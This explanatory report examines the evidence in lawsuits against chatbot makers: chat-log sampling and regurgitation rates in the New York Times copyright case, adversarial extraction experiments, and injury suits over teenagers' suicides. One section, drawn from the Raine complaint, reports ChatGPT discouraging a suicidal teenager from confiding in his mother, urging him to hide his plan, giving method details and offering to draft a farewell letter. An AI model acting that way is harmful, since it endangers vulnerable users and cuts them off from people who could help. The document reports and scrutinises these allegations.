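The Times asked for the training evidence in February 2024. At a hearing that September, OpenAI said it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. Wang ordered a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could run searches on OpenAI's laptops.

The two sides disagree about what happened there. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software. They also said that OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one machine in November 2024. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and the Times only had to run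 its searches again.

The publishers then spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. The search for training evidence eventually produced results. PPC Land reports that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million articles and that, according to OpenAI, the publishers' experts believe OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of them.

### Chats that users had deleted

OpenAI did not keep conversations that users had deleted or those from "Temporary Chat", a mode that leaves no history. At a conference in January 2025, Wang raised the possibility that people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall would delete the conversation afterwards. If they did, the surviving logs would contain fewer copied articles than the full set of conversations.

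Wang (2025) recalled in *Order* that she had at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. On 13 May 2025, however, she ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order overrode the choices of users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Stein upheld the order in June, ruling that it was a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

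Wang asked for a way to test that inference. *Proposed Order Re* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which she had told OpenAI to draft, describes a comparison of two random samples from one month of American use, each containing five million prompts with their replies. One sample would come from all chats and the other only from chats that were neither temporary nor deleted. OpenAI would search the prompts for the publishers' names, their web addresses and the word "paywall", then compare the number of hits.

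This design could easily have missed a real difference, because the first sample would also consist mostly of chats that users had kept. Suppose that a search term appears in 100 of every million retained chats and 200 of every million deleted chats, and that a tenth of all chats are deleted. The mixed sample would then have a rate of 110 per million. With five million chats in each sample, OpenAI would be comparing 550 hits with 500, and chance alone produces a gap that large about one time in eight. A sample of five million deleted chats would have given 1,000 hits, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

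OpenAI carried out a sampling exercise on Wang's order, but the publishers' public filing redacts the result. The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI resume its normal deletion from 26 September 2025 but required it to keep what it had already set aside.

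### How many chats to sample

The parties argued separately over older logs. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. In July the publishers asked for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million. It stores old logs in compressed form and argued that each additional record would add to the cost of retrieving the logs and removing personal details.

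A random sample gives every chat the same chance of selection, so the rate in the sample should be close to the rate in all the logs. How close depends on the number of chats in the sample, and hardly at all on the share of the total they make up. For a rare behaviour, a good approximation at 95% confidence is:

n ≈ 3.84 ÷ (p × e²)

Here n is the number of chats needed, p is the share of chats that show the behaviour, and e is the acceptable error as a fraction of p. If ChatGPT does something in one chat in 10,000, fewer than four million chats are enough to measure the rate to within 10%. If it does something in one chat in a million, the same precision requires 384 million. The right sample size therefore depended on how rare regurgitation was, which no one could yet say when the parties were arguing over the sample.

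A California court had already faced this problem in *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying song lyrics. On 23 May 2025 the court adopted a formula for the size of a sample of chats with Claude, and OpenAI used the same formula in its draft order in New York to arrive at five million. Wang and the Times later cited the five million conversations Anthropic had produced as a reason for OpenAI to produce its own. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's decision set no precedent for other companies' users.

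The publishers accepted 20 million as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

### The privacy objection

OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) proposed to find the potentially relevant logs by n-gram matching and make only those available. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. A program can split an article into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and search the logs for each one. This method will find copied sentences but not a close paraphrase.

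In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case. It estimated that 200 to 1,200 of them (0.001% to 0.006%) were potentially relevant, and said the publishers had conceded the point. Wang did not accept that they had. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

OpenAI had promised to "de-identify" the logs, which means removing names, email addresses, phone numbers and other details that point to a person. This works well for forms with fixed fields but less well for free text. If Hanna Reid, the invented job applicant, had asked ChatGPT for help with her CV, software could delete her name and address. It would probably leave the story of a planner who took four years off for her children and got a rejection eleven minutes after applying. A former colleague might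 identify her from that story, although a stranger could not.

On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk when a protective order already restricted who could see the material. In December she refused to reconsider, noting that OpenAI had paid to de-identify the entire sample, which made little sense if the company had never meant to produce it.

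OpenAI (2025) appealed to Stein, arguing that disclosure on this scale violated the rule that discovery must be proportional to the needs of the case. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he cited the protections Wang had relied on, which were the reduced sample, the de-identification and the protective order. He also rejected OpenAI's comparison with a wiretap case, because people on a tapped phone do not know they are being recorded, whereas ChatGPT users voluntarily give their words to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business. He wrote that no case law required a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

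The wiretap argument is legally sound but would not reassure many users, since someone who tells ChatGPT about an illness has not chosen to tell a newspaper's lawyers. The protective order addresses their concern better, because OpenAI says it provided the logs under controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that are not directly relevant.

OpenAI's alternative was also flawed because, if OpenAI had run the search and handed over only the matches, the publishers could not have known what the search missed. Privacy does not justify this flaw. OpenAI could have produced the matches along with a random sample of, for example, 100,000 chats that did not match, so that the publishers could estimate how many relevant chats the search had missed. That sample would have been about 0.5% of the number of conversations the court ordered OpenAI to produce.

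### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI produced the sample on 15 December 2025, while its appeal was pending. An AI tool had blacked out more than 19 billion items, an average of almost a thousand per conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang called this "mind boggling" and the data "unusable". OpenAI said it had "augmented" an existing redaction tool, and she replied that this was no excuse after months of fighting over the logs.

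Redaction on this scale is a particular problem for measuring regurgitation, because news articles are full of names, places and dates. Suppose ChatGPT copied every word of this invented sentence: "Mayor Ellen Ruiz told the Dayton council on Tuesday that the bridge would not reopen before the spring." If a privacy tool blacks out the mayor's name, the city and the day, the longest run of words left is the last nine. A search for runs of 16 words would then miss the copied sentence.

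A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hides many names and web addresses, including their own, which makes it harder to search.

### Logs from before the filter

OpenAI had assembled other collections of chats for Project Giraffe, its internal work on regurgitation. One, which existed by June 2023, contained 78 million conversations, and another contained 10 million. On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce these 88 million logs, along with parts of its president's journal. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the chats date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation of protected books and news articles.

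These logs matter because they record what the models did without the filter. Once the filter was in place, a low rate of reproduction could mean that the models had memorised little or that the filter caught most of what they reproduced. OpenAI had argued that the collections were incomplete and unrepresentative. In May 2026, after opposing their production for months, it told the publishers that the larger collection had been available since April 2025 on the machine they used to inspect training data. The publishers answered that OpenAI had either overlooked its own disclosure or hidden it from them.

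### What the experts counted

OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief filed on 4 September 2026, contains the main public results. OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million chats for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation, a rate of 0.00012%. The brief also lists the rates calculated by the publishers' experts. The last column below converts each rate to a number of chats out of 20 million.

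| Whose expert | Reported rate | Per million chats | Chats in 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1.2 | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 1.1 | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 0.2 | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| *The Intercept* | 0.000002% | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The number of chats in which ChatGPT regurgitated an article cannot be 0.4, so at least the last two experts must have used a different set of logs. Elsewhere, the brief mentions 108 million conversations, the total of the 20 million sample and the two older collections. With that total, the last two rates would correspond to about nine and two chats, respectively.

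OpenAI presents the publishers' figures as a range, from 0.000002% to 0.00011%. But if each of the publishers' experts looked for a different client's articles, the rates should be added. The total is 1.4 per million, slightly more than OpenAI's expert found. The two sides evidently agree on the order of magnitude, at least for copying that a search for exact words can detect.

According to the brief, the longest copied passages that the experts identified were 29 and 43 words. OpenAI reports similar results for the authors suing in the same proceedings. According to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026), OpenAI says that at most 0.00007% of logs contained text from their books, typically a few dozen words.

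The public version of OpenAI's brief does not state how many matching words count as verbatim regurgitation. This threshold can greatly change the result, since a ten-word minimum would also count stock phrases and famous quotations, while a 50-word minimum would have excluded even the longest passages here. The Times and the Daily News group have published their threshold for a different question, whether an article was in the training data. PPC Land reports that 80% of the article's three-word sequences must appear in OpenAI's copy and that the two texts must share a run of 16 words.

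In their public filings, the publishers criticize the sample but do not offer a competing rate, because they are not yet asking for judgment on OpenAI's outputs. Their own request for judgment, a 92-page brief filed the same day, asks the court to rule against OpenAI only on how it acquired the articles and trained on them. They say their claims about outputs must wait until the court decides whether OpenAI spoiled the evidence.

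### Rare for one user, common for the company

Chance considerably affects a count as small as 24. Another random 20 million chats might have contained 18 cases or 31. If the cases are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, as statisticians usually assume for rare events, the 95% interval is about 15 to 36 cases, so the true rate is probably between 0.8 and 1.8 per million chats. At the same rate, the 120 million chats that the publishers wanted would have contained about 144 cases and narrowed the interval to between 1.0 and 1.4 per million. This would have been a modest gain for six times as many private conversations.

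OpenAI can fairly call copying rare. At 1.2 copied passages per million conversations, someone who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 1 in 800 chance of receiving one. A publisher can also fairly say that there are many copied passages, because OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models every week. If each has ten conversations a week, the same rate gives about 12,000 copied passages a week, with an interval of roughly 8,000 to 18,000.

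Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on the legal question. Harm to the market for news depends mainly on how many readers use ChatGPT instead of buying a newspaper, and a 30-word passage in one chat in a million is unlikely to replace many subscriptions. But an individual reproduction might infringe copyright however rare such reproductions are.

Chats about recipes and other unrelated subjects also lower the rate, because they give ChatGPT no occasion to reproduce a news article. OpenAI estimated that 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample were potentially relevant. If all 24 cases were among them, ChatGPT regurgitated an article in 2% to 12% of those chats. This calculation is rough, because the 24 cases and the estimate of relevance come from different searches. Still, it shows why a rate per million chats is a poor guide to what happens when someone asks ChatGPT for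 a particular article.

OpenAI's expert also reviewed 68 alleged regurgitations that the two sides' experts had identified in the 108 million conversations in their first reports. He concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. This suggests that many of these users had named the article or pasted in part of it, though his findings come from one side's brief.

If the 68 cases include the 24 from the main sample, only 44 came from the 88 million older logs, or 0.5 per million. That is less than half the rate in the main sample, although one would expect a higher rate without the filter. The experts may have searched the older logs less thoroughly. Some of the 24 may also come from chats in which ChatGPT had just fetched an article from the web, and the older logs contain no such chats. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

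### Forcing a model to repeat an article

Experts on both sides also ran their own experiments. OpenAI's expert wrote prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, collected more than 68,000 replies, and found no regurgitation. In a second study, he used adversarial prompts, which are designed to make the model repeat its training data. He randomly chose one article from each of the publishers' 19 outlets and sent more than 9,400 prompts, almost 500 per article. On average, he recovered 2.3% of an article's text.

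The experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used far more prompts, more than 250 million. They also had access to unreleased OpenAI models and to settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot change. They recovered some text from fewer than 2.6% of their clients' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those articles.

These percentages come from OpenAI, which has good reason to choose small ones. At 4.4%, an 800-word article would yield about 35 words, close to the length of the passages in the real chats. But the Times alone claims about six million articles, and 2.6% of them is about 157,000. An average of 2.3% across 19 articles could mean that every article yielded a sentence, or that one yielded 44% of its text and the others nothing. A publisher would worry much more about the second result, and the public version does not rule it out.

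The study that found no regurgitation is weaker evidence than its 68,000 replies might suggest, because its prompts covered only 710 articles and the roughly 96 replies per article are not independent tests. When a random sample of n items contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 710 articles, that is about 0.4%, or some 46,000 of the 10.8 million articles in the lawsuit.

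Forced extraction shows what a model has memorised, because text that the model reproduces word for word at sufficient length must be stored in its weights in some form. This helps establish whether the model itself contains copies of articles, but it provides almost no evidence of how often users receive them, since few people would paste the opening of an article into a chatbot hundreds of times to get the next sentence. The logs show what users received, but they don't reveal any memorised articles that nobody asked for.

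OpenAI has accused the Times of confusing the two since 2024, when it said that the newspaper had manipulated prompts to produce the copied articles attached to its complaint. In March 2026 OpenAI was still trying to obtain those prompts and question the consultant who had worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The request was reasonable, because an example of regurgitation means something different if the prompt was "What happened in the taxi market?" than if it contained the first half of the article.

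OpenAI compares its 4.4% with the 16% of a book that experts extracted from Google's search results in the *Google Books* case, where the appeals court still found fair use. This comparison needs care because a reader gets little from 16% of a novel in scattered snippets, but the first 35 words of a news report often contain the news. However, copyright does not protect the facts in those words, only the way the reporter expressed them.

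### How far the sample can be trusted

The sample covers only part of what people did with OpenAI's models. Anderson Kill, a law firm, notes that the sample leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies. It also contains nothing from the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. Some of the missing material may contain more copying than the sample does. The publishers list customised versions of ChatGPT with names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall", and people who used them are among those most likely to have deleted their chats.

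OpenAI also replaced some of the randomly selected chats. The publishers say it replaced more than a million because the originals had since been deleted, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They describe the replacements as 10% of the sample and, in one place, as over two million chats. The two counts add up to about 1.73 million, or 8.7%, unless "more than a million" means considerably more.

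These replacements can have only a limited effect on the results. At the rate in the rest of the sample, the 1.73 million missing chats would contain two cases of regurgitation. Doubling the total would take another 24 cases, so ChatGPT would have had to regurgitate articles about 12 times as often in the missing chats. This is possible if people deleted chats to hide copying, but the overall rate would still be only 2.4 per million chats.

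A shortage of web-search chats in the sample could be more serious. When ChatGPT searches the web, it bases its answer on the pages it fetches, which the publishers call grounding. It can repeat an article it has just fetched much more easily than one from its training data. The publishers' expert concluded that the substitutions left too few web-search chats in the sample, but the public filing redacts the percentages. If, for example, these chats made up 10% of all chats but only 5% of the sample, and ChatGPT regurgitated an article in ten of every million of them, correcting the balance would raise the overall rate from 1.2 per million to about 1.7.

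The publishers also object to more than verbatim copying in these chats. A detailed summary of a fetched article could satisfy a reader without repeating a single sentence, and a search for exact words would miss it. OpenAI responds that summarising facts does not infringe copyright. It adds that in over 96% of the cases where the publishers say its web tool copied an article, the tool received only a short snippet from Microsoft's search engine Bing.

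The redactions probably hid some matches too, unless the experts had a cleaner version of the logs. The count of 24 is therefore probably somewhat too low, though none of the known faults is nearly large enough to suggest that regurgitation was common. The result is also dated, because the most recent chats in the sample are from November 2024 and OpenAI has replaced its main models several times since. Nobody outside the case can repeat the count, and the access restrictions prevent researchers from searching the logs for other behaviours.

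### The request for sanctions

On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. The law professor Robin Feldman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this step is unusual. The claims described below are mostly allegations, and the publishers' public filing hides much of the testimony behind them.

The publishers' central claim is that OpenAI could search its data all along. In May 2025 Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI engineer, said in one of his five sworn declarations that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of output logs for specific content and would have to build one. The publishers say he admitted in a deposition on 8 April 2026 that OpenAI had such tools before they sued. According to their account, staff on Project Giraffe had built software to find the publishers' articles in the training data, remove personal details from chats, and test for regurgitation.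 The publishers argue that if OpenAI had disclosed this, they would not have needed the room in San Francisco or perhaps the sample.

They also accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence. They say it deleted billions of consumer chats and virtually all its API logs after the Times sued, and kept deleting chats after the preservation order of May 2025. They also say it compressed logs on at least 24 occasions, tens of billions in total, which made them unsearchable. Compression made the evidence harder to use but didn't destroy it, since OpenAI was able to decompress logs to produce the 20 million sample.

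Some of the criticism comes from the court. Wang found that objections by OpenAI's lawyers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" Monaco's first deposition in January, and she ordered the second because he had been poorly prepared. In February she described OpenAI's compliance with the preservation order as an "ongoing issue". She had not yet decided whether to impose sanctions.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats for any purpose. They also want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and grounding, to tell the jury so, and to forbid OpenAI to argue otherwise. Under their proposal, the publishers could still use the sample themselves to show how ChatGPT works. They also ask for their legal costs. The Times alone has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies,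 including one against Perplexity, according to the Free Speech Center.

OpenAI responded in August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes OpenAI's accusation that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case", and its claim to have spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued the publishers were presenting routine practices in a hard-fought case as misconduct.

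In earlier filings, OpenAI told the court that Giraffe addressed a different, though closely related, question from the publishers', and that OpenAI could not search all its outputs for any training data. Running a test on 78 million prepared chats is indeed different from searching tens of billions in compressed storage. But Monaco's May 2025 declaration also covered decompressed data, since he wrote of "a large dataset of output logs like decompressed Conversation Data". If the publishers describe his later testimony accurately, that sentence is hard to defend.

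The publishers' demand for a finding of "substantial and systematic" regurgitation is harder to justify on the evidence, since their own experts' rates add up to 1.4 per million. A court can punish a party that withheld evidence by treating a fact as proven, and it may have good reason to. Such a finding would bind OpenAI in this case, but researchers should not cite it as a measurement of what ChatGPT does.

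OpenAI says the publishers withdrew a key study in October 2026, after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded the study without disclosing it. Later that month OpenAI opposed the publishers' motion for summary judgment and repeated its figure of 24 in 20 million, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). No ruling on the sanctions appears to be public, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI may use that figure at trial.

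## Internal company documents from lawsuits against chatbot makers

The experts in the New York copyright case counted copied passages in millions of chats from people who were not involved in the case. Lawsuits over deaths and injuries usually start with one person's conversations and a family that wants to find out what the company knew.

News reports about these cases often mix three kinds of evidence. Chats that the user or family already held show what the chatbot wrote. The complaint that opens a lawsuit contains the plaintiffs' allegations, which no court has tested yet. Discovery can add internal company documents and employee testimony. The injury suits against OpenAI and Character.AI have made many chats and allegations public, but hardly any internal documents.

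### Adam Raine's chats

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents searched his devices, found thousands of chats with ChatGPT, and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes the chats at length. Adam began using ChatGPT for geometry and chemistry homework in September 2024 and was writing to it about suicide by late autumn.

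ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he get medical attention, but it also told him it was "wise" to avoid opening up to his mother about his pain. When he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him, it urged him to keep the evidence hidden. It answered technical questions about the method he later used and offered to help him write a farewell letter to his parents.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the selected quotations need more context, which the company gave the court along with the transcripts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its defence that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. OpenAI also points out that he described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, and the complaint quotes him saying so.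 That history makes it harder to prove what caused his death, but it also made the harmful replies more dangerous.

The lawyers counted 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages, six times as many as in Adam's. The count probably includes messages recommending a suicide hotline, so it is less informative than it looks.

They also write that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. These figures may not come from inside the company. The passage containing them cites no internal log, and anyone who has the chats can produce such scores with OpenAI's Moderation API, which is available to outside developers. If the lawyers calculated the scores after Adam's death, the scores show that OpenAI's tool could recognise danger in his messages, but not that OpenAI received a warning at the time or that an employee read one.

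The complaint dates the exchange about the farewell letter to five days before Adam's death in one passage and to 10 April, the day before his death, in another. The timestamps in the chat file would settle the date.

### What is known about GPT-4o's testing

Adam used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. His parents' lawyers allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. They quote an employee who said staff had "planned the launch after-party" before they knew whether the model was safe.

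The complaint attributes the one-week claim to "reports", not to OpenAI's files. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint in another case, repeats the claim and the employee's remark without adding new evidence.

The claim may also concern the wrong tests. The complaint quotes OpenAI's preparedness team as admitting that the process was "squeezed", but this team assesses catastrophic risks. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would not reveal how it treats a depressed teenager after hundreds of messages. The family needs documents that show whether OpenAI planned tests of long emotional conversations, and whether it dropped or shortened them.

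The table sorts four of the lawyers' claims by their current source.

| Claim | Current source | Internal record that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother | His chats | None needed |
| OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages | No internal log cited | Moderation records for his account |
| OpenAI cut safety testing to one week | Press reports | Test plans and launch approvals from spring 2024 |
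| OpenAI's data showed more mental health crises after May 2024 | "Information and belief" | Internal usage reports |

Lawyers write "on information and belief" when they think something is true but have no first-hand knowledge of it. American courts allow this before discovery.

Some of the best evidence on testing comes from OpenAI's publications. The GPT-5 system card, a safety report published in August 2025, shows that the older GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5% on conversations with several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions".

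The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. This is plausible, but a 2025 report cannot establish which tests the company ran in 2024. The lower score also does not mean that GPT-4o failed in 26.5% of real conversations about self-harm, since testers usually choose difficult conversations.

The lawyers also blame changes in OpenAI's published rules for its models. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. The Model Spec, which replaced them in May 2024, required it to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". A version from February 2025 kept the last instruction but also barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. ChatGPT's offer to help with the farewell letter seems to break that rule. To find out whether the instruction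 to keep talking contributed, an expert would need to see how OpenAI used these rules in training.

At a hearing in a separate lawsuit, the New York copyright case, OpenAI described in June 2025 how its models avoid reproducing protected text. The Raines' lawyers cite this to argue that the company could also have ended Adam's conversations. Recognising a known text is much easier than judging whether a teenager is in danger, but that difficulty is a weaker excuse for letting the conversations continue if OpenAI's systems did flag hundreds of his messages as he sent them.

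### What one transcript can establish

A transcript can prove that a chatbot in public use behaved in a certain way at least once. A complete transcript can also show how the behaviour developed, such as whether ChatGPT recommended help less often as Adam's conversations grew longer. But it cannot show how often the behaviour occurs, because lawyers chose the case for its terrible outcome and nobody knows how many similar conversations went well.

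Suppose chatbot A has a million conversations with people in crisis and handles 1% of them badly, while chatbot B has 100,000 and handles 10% badly. Each has mishandled 10,000 conversations. If one in 500 of those leads to a lawsuit, both companies face 20 lawsuits with equally disturbing transcripts, although B is ten times as likely to mishandle such a conversation. Measuring the difference requires a fair sample of logs, as in the copyright case.

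In another complaint against OpenAI, a woman who accuses a ChatGPT user of sending her death threats cites an internal label, "Mass Casualty Weapons", that OpenAI had not disclosed. Her lawyers are wrong to argue that the label's existence strongly suggests a widespread problem, because a company might well create a label for something very rare if a single case could be disastrous.

Discovery could help show how likely a chatbot was to give the reply recorded in a transcript. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same conversation can produce different replies. With the original version of the model, its instructions and the user's saved memories, an expert could replay a conversation up to the decisive message and generate 1,000 replies. Three dangerous replies would mean the user was very unlucky, while 600 would mean the model was likely to respond badly to anyone in that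 conversation. The test would require the company to keep the old model in working order, and it would not show how often people have such conversations.

### Sewell Setzer's last messages

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, before the Raines filed their lawsuit. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on the company's app, Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters. According to Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, the case moved into discovery after the court refused to dismiss it on 21 May 2025.

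The family already knew that in his last conversation with the chatbot, Sewell had asked what it would say if he could "come home" to it right now, and it had replied, "Please do, my sweet king." Through the lawsuit, Garcia's lawyers obtained other messages he had written in his last minutes. But Garcia (2025) told the US Senate that she had not been allowed to read them, because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

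That claim is hard to accept for Sewell's own words, which could not reveal how the model works. The chatbot's replies might offer some clues to its hidden instructions, but the company shows such replies to users every day. European parents could have a different problem, because the GDPR does not cover dead people's data, although member states can make their own rules for it.

The case ended before trial. ABC 17 News reports that Character.AI, its founders and Google settled in January 2026 with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) also covers Character.AI's ban on minors, the company's most substantial response to such cases. Discovery lasted more than seven months, but it seems that no internal test results or records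 of how the company decided to release its chatbots became public.

### The attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. They should therefore not count as eight independent investigations.

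The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and support for delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. A deception claim depends on a difference between what the company told the public and what was true, so internal test results would be especially useful to the states.

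For now, the states' evidence about what OpenAI knew comes largely from whistleblowers and the company's own admissions. One admission concerns an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The states cite it in the claims described in the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If that claim survives, it could give Iowa access to records that a case about one teenager's chats would probably not reach.

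OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In the quoted statement, OpenAI does not address the claims about agents. Florida had already sued in June and British Columbia in September. Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

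State attorneys general have an advantage over families because consumer protection laws usually let them demand documents before they sue. Florida opened a criminal investigation into advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the suspect in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that prosecutors subpoenaed information about OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users' threats of harm.

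In a civil suit over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The transcript alone is not enough to test the first argument. A request should also cover any automatic flags on his account and the names of employees who opened them.

### Musk v. OpenAI and the president's journal

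A lawsuit that has little to do with users has made more public about OpenAI's leaders. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, claims that it betrayed its mission as a charity by taking billions from Microsoft and planning to operate for profit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case to a jury in January 2026. OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless.

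Some testimony and private writing became public before the trial. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, gave a deposition in October 2025 about a 52-page memo he wrote for OpenAI's board in 2023, before it briefly dismissed Altman. In the memo, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying to executives. He testified that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked all of it with the people involved.

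This testimony is relevant to safety because a board cannot supervise a model's release if executives mislead it. But much of the memo was second-hand, and Sutskever's oath covers only what he himself knew. Murati's own testimony would be better evidence of what Altman told her.

Musk's lawyers also obtained the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The entries that drew the most attention are from 2017 and are about whether OpenAI should become a for-profit company and what role Musk should have. They are good evidence of what Brockman was thinking because he was not writing for an audience. They could not contain anything about ChatGPT's behaviour, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 2022.

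The spring 2026 trial also dealt with money and control. Musk testified that he would not have given OpenAI his resources if he had known its founders intended to run it for profit. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) describes how Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document and accidentally made it possible to introduce evidence about his $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI.

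Musk did not have to prove how often a model deceives people or helps them do something dangerous, so his lawyers had little reason to seek that evidence. An email showing that an executive skipped a safety review would be strong evidence about how the company makes decisions, but it would not establish that the model was unsafe, because the review might have found nothing wrong.

The journal then became evidence in the copyright litigation. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give parts of it to the newspapers and authors and said she would explain her reasons later, according to Bloomberg Law. A likely reason is that American law allows much higher damages for deliberate copyright infringement, so an executive's private thoughts can matter. The order does not give the public a right to read the journal.

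### What discovery revealed about Meta

Lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media have produced internal company documents of a kind that the chatbot cases lack. In October 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let plaintiffs' lawyers show several of these documents in a California courtroom for the first time. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) reports that the companies had discussed negative links between their platforms and users' mental health. A New Mexico court also unsealed messages between Meta executives before the state's case went to trial.

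The most useful example is Project Mercury, which plaintiffs described in a November 2025 brief in the federal cases. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to study people who stopped using Facebook for a week. According to the brief, these people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing the result. Meta replied that the method was flawed because people who believed Facebook was bad for them would report feeling better without it.

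The objection is fair, because participants inevitably knew they had left Facebook. But the study covered many users, unlike a single teenager's messages, and the documents also showed how the company reacted to an unwelcome result. OpenAI may have comparable studies. The Raines' lawyers allege that its internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises, and a report with those figures would be much more informative than another complaint.

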